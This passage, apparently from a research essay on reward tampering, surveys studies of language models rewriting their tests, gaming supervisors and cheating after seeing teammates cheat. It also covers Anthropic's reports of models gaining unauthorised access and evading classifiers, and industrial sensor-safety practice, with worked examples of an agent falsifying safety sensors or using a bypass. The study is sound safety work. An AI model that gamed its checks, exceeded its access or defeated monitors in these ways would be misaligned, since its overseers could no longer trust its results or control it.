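The training records favour the second possibility. When write access was available, many of the models' answers included an attempt to rewrite the tests even at the first training step, before training could have taught them to. But most of these early attempts failed. If the 2.5% and 1.9% figures include only successful rewrites, the models trained without access might have kept making failed attempts.

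The later behavior of the models with write access resembles the problem of the imperfect barrier. The first tests they rewrote contained real checks that their own programs couldn't pass, so the attempts earned little reward. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models went back to trying to solve the problems. Few of their solutions worked, and after about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, now so that they always passed. This pattern appeared in all five training runs of both models.

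Repeated failure therefore discouraged tampering for only about 15 steps. The researchers found that honest success affected whether and when the models returned to it. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly and never returned to tampering, though Llama-3.2-3B did. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models returned to tampering sooner. A barrier that makes tampering fail may not discourage it for long if the task is too hard for the agent to earn reward honestly and the barrier still has a gap the agent can find.

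However, access doesn't always lead to tampering. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to induce reward hacking by training Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on exploitable programming tasks. Despite many variations in the training, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks, so without such a prompt a barrier would have prevented little hacking.

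*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) also trained pairs of models with and without loopholes. Its purpose was to build a hacking detector, and the researchers kept training each model that had a loophole until it earned more reward than its counterpart. This guarantees examples of hacking to study, but it isn't designed to measure how often exposure to a loophole leads to hacking. Some of the loopholes were hints in the prompt, which a model can exploit without altering the reward process.

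### What models never try

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* includes one grid world where the agent can tamper. The agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make every tomato look watered. Without training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.3 and a hidden reward of 3.4, and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 10.7 and 3.6. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both, so it showed no sign of tampering. The prompts didn't explain the task or the reward, so it is hard to tell whether the other models tampered deliberately or used the bucket without understanding what it did.

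The researchers did not run reinforcement learning on the tomato task, but their results on four other tasks show how strongly training depends on what a model happens to try. Before training, the small Qwen2.5 models scored near the bottom and did not show the gap between observed and hidden reward that appeared later. In a boat race, they then learned to collect reward by moving back and forth over one tile, and never discovered that completing laps would earn more. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward close to zero.

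In another task, models were punished for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor was present. They settled on the shortcut and never found the safe route. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed this but didn't prevent it. The supervisor was like a barrier that is missing in some episodes, and those episodes were enough to make the shortcut worthwhile. Adding a barrier later could stop the shortcut from being rewarded, but the model would still have to discover the honest behaviour. This suggests that barriers work best when they are in place from the start.

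### Exploitable training environments at Anthropic

The idea that training on exploitable tasks can have wider effects is older than these experiments. *From Rebound to Remedy* cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) as evidence that hacking can carry over to new prompts and evaluations, and *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) as evidence that it can lead to broader misalignment.

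Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports similar concerns about the training of its own models. The company published the statement on 31 August, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The incidents Anthropic had reported in July resembled the unlocked cage, because the models had been told that they had no internet access but a set-up mistake had left it open. The models used that access, though they weren't trying to alter a reward sensor.

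According to Anthropic, training environments that models can cheat, or can solve only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Neither behaviour requires access to the reward process, but the notes fit Finnveden's worry that imperfect rewards teach a model to attend to whoever is judging it.

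In April, Anthropic paused changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration mistakes, and put them back only after repairing them. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The company has also added a classifier to its riskier environments to detect escape attempts, and says it adapted the classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

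To see what these efforts might have prevented, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or reviewers had found hackable. In simulations, this model was willing to tamper with its own reward function, break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

The experiment supports the view that rewarding cheating can make a model more willing to tamper in new situations. It is weaker evidence that an unreachable reward teaches restraint, because Anthropic doesn't mention in its statement a model trained on repaired versions of the same 80 environments. Such a model would have practised the same skills for just as long, so any difference between the two models would come from the loopholes. Anthropic also says that training aimed directly at alignment substantially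 reduced hacking, which suggests that developers needn't rely only on removing loopholes.

Testing for the learned tendency is difficult too. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks hadn't revealed how severe the problem was. It has since added a test with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution, so the model must either fail or break the rules. Anthropic expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

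### How current models behave when they can cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. These are some of the results:

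| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Modern training doesn't have to produce a high rate of cheating, but the developers' methods differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the difference comes from protecting the reward. The scores also include behavior other than tampering. For example, one agent that was asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

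A low rate of cheating may not last once a model meets other agents that cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated in 94% of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on new problems, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no teammates' work. An agent trained with a completely unreachable reward could therefore still learn to cheat from a single example after training.

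### A fuller experiment

The comparison in *From Rebound to Remedy* could be extended to separate the competing predictions. Researchers would start with identical copies of one model and give all but one of them the same amount of training on the same tasks:

| Group | Access to the scorer during training | Result of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No training | None |
| Open | Can change it | Full reward |
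| Absent | Nothing to change | No attempt possible |
| Sealed | Can try to change it | No extra reward |
| Leaky | Sealed against all methods but one | Full reward for that method |
| Sealed but easy to game | Can try to change it | No extra reward, but the scorer accepts some wrong work |

The researchers would then test every group, without further training, in a setting where tampering works. They would count both failed and successful tampering attempts, and use both a familiar scorer and an unfamiliar one. Some tasks should be too hard to solve honestly, since the incentive to tamper is strongest there. Distinguishing a 2% tampering rate from a 5% rate would take roughly 600 task attempts per group, and several training runs per group to account for chance differences between runs.

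If an agent learns nothing about opportunities to tamper that it never encounters, the absent group should tamper about as often as the untrained one. If failed attempts teach an agent not to tamper, the sealed group should tamper less than either. If Turner is right, the absent and sealed groups should both rarely tamper, even when the models understand exactly how the scorer works. If Finnveden is right, the group with the easily gamed scorer should tamper more than the ordinary sealed group, although neither ever gained anything from touching the scorer.

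Finally, the researchers could resume training with the scorer open to every group and count the rounds until tampering became common. Two groups that both start at 2% might differ greatly in this count. A developer who expects a barrier to fail occasionally would want to know whether its model would pick up the habit after ten successful attempts or ten thousand.

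## What industrial control systems do about sensor placement, and how far it carries over

Engineers in refineries, chemical plants and power stations have long had to protect measurements from faults in the equipment that acts on them. Their standards focus mainly on whether a single fault or intruder could affect both the equipment that runs a process and the equipment that checks it, and give little weight to distance. This is close to the question of whether an agent has write access to its reward process. But a reward-maximising controller is neither a broken part nor a hostile outsider, which are the main threats the standards address.

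### A control loop and its safety system

A gas furnace's control loop has the parts that NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes. (Operational technology means computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.) A sensor measures the gas pressure, a controller compares the measurement with a target called the set point, and an actuator, here a valve, changes the gas flow. The cycle repeats continuously, in some loops every few milliseconds.

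Many hazardous processes also have a *safety instrumented system*, which waits until a measurement crosses a fixed limit and then brings the process to a safe state. It has sensors, a computer called a logic solver, and valves or switches. If the gas pressure gets too high, the logic solver closes a shut-off valve and the fire goes out. The furnace therefore has two causal routes from the gas pressure now to the gas pressure later:

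- control: ○ pressure → ○ control sensor → □ controller → ○ control valve → ○ later pressure
- safety: ○ pressure → ○ safety sensor → ○ logic solver → ○ shut-off valve → ○ later pressure

The two sensors can sit side by side on the same pipe. The controller can change the safety reading by changing the gas pressure, which the reading is meant to track, but it can't change the safety sensor's settings or the logic solver's limits. This removes the most obvious tampering path without moving the sensors apart.

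### What IEC 61511 requires

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets the requirements for these systems in its standard IEC 61511. The first edition (IEC, 2003) required designers to keep the ordinary control system separate from and independent of the safety system, to the extent that the safety system needs this to work. The current edition, from 2016, has a similar qualification. Ed Marszal, who heads the consultancy Kenexis and has contributed to US work on the standard since 1994, points out that the clause requires separation and starts to weaken that requirement in the same sentence. The two systems may exchange information and even share devices if the designer can show that a failure of the control system won't compromise the safety system.

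Sharing a sensor between control and protection can be dangerous. Suppose the furnace's only pressure sensor sticks slightly below the set point. The controller keeps opening the valve to bring the pressure up. The real pressure climbs, but the logic solver reads the same stuck sensor and takes no action. Because one fault can both create the danger and disable the protection, IEC rules out this kind of sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

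Other clauses restrict write access. Unless a safety review allows the access, designers have to write-protect "smart" sensors, whose settings can be changed remotely. The operators' screens must not allow changes to the safety program. If the control system has to send the safety system a value, designers should let it write only to specific variables. Switches that bypass a safety function need a key or a password.

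IEC also doesn't let designers claim that the ordinary controller reduces a risk by a factor of ten or more unless that controller meets the safety standard too. One reason is that a fault in the controller may start the accident.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, defines independence as a system's ability to act alone, without depending on other systems or being influenced by them. It treats physical separation as one possible defence against shared failures, along with different technology, manufacturers and software, so the safety sensor does not have to be far away.

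The industry has moved towards less physical separation. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from an industry group, describes older safety systems that have no connection to the control system. Newer ones increasingly share a network with it, and in a few plants both run on the same logic solver. According to NIST, one advantage is that the safety system can pass information to the control system.

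### Three sensors and one shared cause

Because any sensor can fail, a safety system may use three and act when two of them report danger. Suppose each sensor has a probability p = 0.01 of missing a dangerous pressure, and the failures are independent. The system misses the danger if at least two sensors fail, which has a probability of

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 34 times better than a single sensor.

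Suppose 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables all three at once, such as a power fault or a technician who calibrates them all wrongly. The probability of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Independent failures, with probability 0.0095 per sensor, add roughly 0.0003. The total is about 0.0008, and the shared cause accounts for nearly two-thirds of it.

Adding more sensors of the same kind doesn't help much. With five sensors and a majority vote, the independent failures almost disappear, but the total is still about 0.0005. Keeping the original three sensors and halving the share of failures that have a common cause would give nearly the same improvement. This is why IEC makes designers assess what their protective systems have in common. Its example is a process material that might block both a relief valve and a safety sensor.

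The 61508 Association notes that physically separating the controllers can protect them from the same fire, heat or electromagnetic interference. Devices separated from each other in this way can still be close to the process. Moving three sensors apart does not protect against other shared causes of failure, such as a calibration error that affects all of them.

### Why sensors sit close to the process

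A distant sensor can make control unstable. Suppose the furnace's pressure is 10 units too high, and at each step the controller removes the whole of the error it measures. If the measurements are d steps old, the error x follows

x(t + 1) = x(t) − x(t − d)

Starting from an error of 10, with no error before that, the results are:

| Delay | Error at steps 0 to 9 |
|---|---|
| None | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
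| One step | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10, 0, −10 |
| Two steps | 10, 10, 10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30 |

With current measurements, the controller fixes the problem in one step. With a one-step delay, it keeps correcting errors that are already gone, so the pressure swings up and down forever. With a two-step delay, the swings grow. For the swings to die out, the controller has to remove less than about 62% of the measured error per step with a two-step delay, and less than about 15% with a ten-step delay, so every disturbance lasts longer.

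An electrical signal crosses a factory almost instantly, so a long cable adds almost no delay. Delays arise when gas or liquid has to flow to the sensor, or when a message waits in a busy network. NIST says that some systems may need to do their computing as close as possible to the sensors and actuators to reduce such delays. A safety sensor must also respond early enough for the system to prevent the hazard. If a dangerous pressure can build up in ten seconds and the shut-off valve takes six to close, the sensor and logic solver have at most four seconds to respond.

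Accuracy is another reason to keep sensors close to the process. Some pressure sensors connect to the process through a narrow pipe called an impulse line, and IEC warns that frozen material, suspended solids or condensation can distort the reading. A longer pipe makes these problems more likely. In a plant, as in training, moving a sensor away from the task can therefore make its signal less accurate even when nothing tampers with it.

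### Attacks that leave the readings unchanged

Control theorists have studied where a system needs sensors so that nobody can disturb it without showing up in the measurements. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) calls an attack *perfect* if the measurements are the same as they would be without it:

y(ψ₀, ζ, t) = y(ψ₀, 0, t) for all t ≥ 0

Here y stands for the measurements, ψ₀ for the system's starting state and ζ for the attack.

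The parcel robot could carry out such an attack. If it should shelve 12 parcels, it could shelve 2 and make the counter register 10 extra arrivals, so the counter would still read 12. This works because the robot can influence the single reading in two ways and make them cancel out. If each parcel weighs 2 kilograms, a scale under the shelf would reveal the missing parcels by showing 4 kilograms instead of 24. The robot would then have to fool the scale too, for example by putting a 20-kilogram weight on the shelf.

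A control system can be drawn as a graph in which connected parts influence each other. If an attacker controls f parts, and every route from them to the sensors passes through at least one of a set of fewer than f other parts, the attacker can usually choose its f signals so that they cancel out before reaching the sensors. Weerakkody, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *A Graph Theoretic Characterization of Perfect Attackability and Detection*, express this kind of condition using *vertex separators*, sets of nodes whose removal cuts one part of a graph off from another. They use it to design the smallest communication networks in which no undetectable attack is possible.

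The survey gives a simpler condition that guarantees the same protection, which is that the graph is (f + 1)-connected, meaning it stays in one piece after losing any f nodes. If whoever checks the measurements doesn't know the system's starting state, a (2f + 1)-connected graph is enough. For an attacker who controls two parts, a 3-connected graph is enough if the starting state is known, and a 5-connected graph is enough if it isn't.

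Moving a sensor farther along the same route doesn't help with this, because there is still only one route. It may even make things worse, because if the sensor ends up past the point where several influences merge, its readings no longer distinguish between them. A second sensor upstream of that point would be more useful.

These results cover insiders as well as outsiders, which makes them more relevant to AI agents than most industrial security work. But like the graphical criterion for incentives, they depend on a correct graph, and they assume the attacker controls only a limited number of parts. Someone must also act on any discrepancy, for instance by withholding the reward when the counter and the scale give different readings.

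### Zones, controlled connections and one-way links

Most industrial equipment is now networked, so designers also have to control which computers can reach a sensor. NIST recommends dividing a plant's network into levels or zones, with firewalls that let only authorised traffic pass between neighbouring ones. A buffer network, or "demilitarised zone", sits between the plant's network and the company's office network, and all traffic between the two has to go through monitored services in the buffer.

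ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards on industrial cybersecurity, takes a similar approach. It divides a system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are controlled connections between zones. According to Capula's *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026), HSE is adopting the series as its cybersecurity benchmark for top-tier hazardous sites in Britain.

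A zone's boundaries need not match physical ones. Two devices in one cabinet can belong to different zones, and a network can connect pumping stations hundreds of kilometres apart. Distance often creates more work for defenders. NIST points out that widely spread systems usually need long-range connections such as leased lines or radio, and each of these also has to be protected.

The 61508 Association warns that cybersecurity risks rise as control and safety systems become more integrated. If the two systems share only a network, the safety system can still have its own zone behind firewalls, but they share a zone if they run on the same logic solver. A single workstation that can program both systems also makes it harder to keep their zones separate.

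Attackers have targeted both the links that carry sensor readings and the links that reach safety equipment. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, showed operators normal-looking readings while it damaged the machinery they were monitoring. Triton, malware discovered in 2017, reached a plant's safety controllers through the plant's own network.

A one-way link can close some of these routes. In its hardware form, one side can only transmit and the other can only receive, so nothing on the receiving side can send a command back. A reward sensor could use such a link to report to a computer that cannot change the sensor's settings. But the link doesn't check the readings, so it also passes on false ones.

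### The 2025 guidance on AI

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight partner agencies have applied these ideas to AI. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators to push data out of the plant's network to the AI system, so that the AI has no permanent access to the plant. When data goes on to business networks, it recommends one-way transfer and audited buffers.

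This arrangement suits an AI system that only gives advice. One of the agencies' examples is a program that reads sensor data and recommends when to take equipment out of service for maintenance. It has read access only, and its route back to the plant runs through a person:

□ recommendation → ○ operator's decision → ○ plant

An outward one-way link can't isolate an AI system that runs the plant, because the system has to send commands in. In voluntary guidance from 2025, CISA and its partners advise limiting such systems' active control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They also recommend safety thresholds and a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. They write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these plants. IEC took a comparable position in 2003 by requiring assessors to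 confirm that certain general-purpose logic solvers used no artificial intelligence.

The agencies' most useful advice for reward design is to check the AI system's output against other sensors. They suggest training staff to use temperature, vibration or voltage readings, or their own senses, to judge whether the output is plausible. A reward process could include a similar check, using a measurement that works on a different principle and that the agent doesn't control.

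A human check is less dependable. HSE says designers typically assume an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best. Those figures are for situations such as responding to an alarm, and noticing that a plausible recommendation rests on a false reading is probably harder.

### Controllers that gain from a false reading

A conventional controller follows a fixed rule for turning measurements into valve positions. A stuck sensor can make the controller do harm, but the controller doesn't search for ways to make a sensor stick. A reward-maximising agent might, and this weakens several of the defences.

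The figures for voting sensors depend on most failures being unrelated. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a way to falsify any one of three sensors. If it needs a separate method for each, it has a 2.8% chance of falsifying at least two and so controlling the vote. If the sensors are identical and one method works on all of them, that chance is 10%. The 2.8% would also be higher if the agent could make more than one attempt on each sensor. NIST similarly warns that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. Sensors that work on different principles should hold up better, because a trick that works on a camera is unlikely to work on a scale.

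Firewalls keep out unauthorised commands, but an agent could tamper with its reward using commands it is authorised to send. Suppose an agent earns reward for keeping a room warm and can open a steam valve next to the thermometer. It could heat the thermometer and leave the rest of the room cold. The agent would send only authorised commands and leave the sensor's settings unchanged, so the plant's network defences would have nothing to block.

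An agent may also have a reason to interfere with the safety system. Suppose it runs the furnace and earns 10 points for each hour of production. Running hotter would earn an extra 0.5 points an hour, but it would also trigger a 24-hour shutdown about once every 200 hours of operation. Each shutdown costs 240 points, or 1.2 points per hour of operation, so the agent does better at the normal temperature. If it could make the safety sensor read low, it could run hotter without any shutdowns and keep the extra 0.5 points. The relevant path is:

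□ action → ○ state of the safety sensor → ○ shutdown → ◇ reward

The safety sensor does not help measure the agent's reward, but it still lies on a causal path to that reward. The agent can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on the sensor, according to the graphical criterion for incentives. IEC requires write protection to prevent "inadvertent" changes to smart sensors, but an agent with this incentive would change the sensor deliberately.

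Real safety systems also accept a few commands from the control system. Marszal, of Kenexis, names two routine ones, a reset after a shutdown and a bypass that switches off a safety function, for example during maintenance. He describes an accidental bypass as a dangerous failure. If an agent took over the control system's role, it could use the bypass to disable the protection without tampering with a sensor, so the designer would have to move the bypass to a separate switch that only people can operate.

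Engineering practice and the theory of reward tampering seem to conflict on whether to share sensors. IEC discourages sharing because one fault can defeat both control and protection. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has more reason to keep a sensor accurate if it relies on that sensor itself. A designer could try to get both benefits by keeping two independent sensors and giving the reward only when they agree. The agent would rely on one of them to do its work, so falsifying both would deprive it of some of the information it needs. The comparison has to use the raw reading from the agent's sensor, because otherwise the agent could pass on a false value and still use the true one for its work.

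### China's air-pollution monitors

The automation of air-pollution monitoring in China is a closer parallel, because the people near the monitors could benefit from false readings. The government automated the monitoring to counter suspected local tampering, and Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied the change in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*

Cities switched to automatic monitoring on different days. Greenstone and colleagues compared the pollution reported just before and just after each switch, in 654 comparisons. Automating a monitor should not suddenly change the pollution itself, so a sudden change in the reports suggests that the reporting changed. Reported levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

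In a chart from the American Economic Association, the rise is 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre, roughly 30% of the average after automation. The estimates were positive in more than 70% of cities, and 33 were statistically significant, which suggests that manipulation was widespread.

Part of the jump could come from differences between the old and new instruments. But new instruments that read higher would do so in rich and poor cities alike, and an earlier version of the study found more underreporting in poorer cities. Greenstone and colleagues also found more underreporting where true pollution was higher. Both patterns fit the cost-benefit account of tampering, since a more polluted city has more to gain from a false report and a poorer one may find it harder to pay for cleaner air.

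The false readings probably affected people's decisions too. After automation, online searches for face masks and air filters increased, and such searches strongly predict purchases. Before that, residents had apparently bought too little protection because the reports made the air look cleaner than it was.

Automation appears to have worked by reducing local officials' control over the readings. Distance could not have replaced it, because a monitor has to be in the air it measures. A monitor in a forest 100 kilometres away would be safe from the city's officials, but it would not measure the air the city's residents breathe.

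Officials who can no longer change the reported number can still change the air around the monitor. They could spray water near it or close the nearest road, which would lower the reading without making the rest of the city much cleaner. Chinese courts have since convicted local officials of blocking the air inlets of automatic monitors. The lasting rise in reported pollution suggests that such methods did not restore the earlier underreporting during the study period, but it doesn't show how often officials tried them.

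Using more monitors can make this kind of interference less attractive. Suppose interfering with the air around one monitor takes 1 unit of effort, and cleaning the air of the whole city takes 15. Interfering with every monitor takes less effort than cleaning the air if there are ten monitors, but more if there are twenty, so the official then does better by cleaning the air. The extra monitors help only if each one requires separate interference. If the official can alter the software that combines the readings, interference takes the same effort with twenty monitors as with one.
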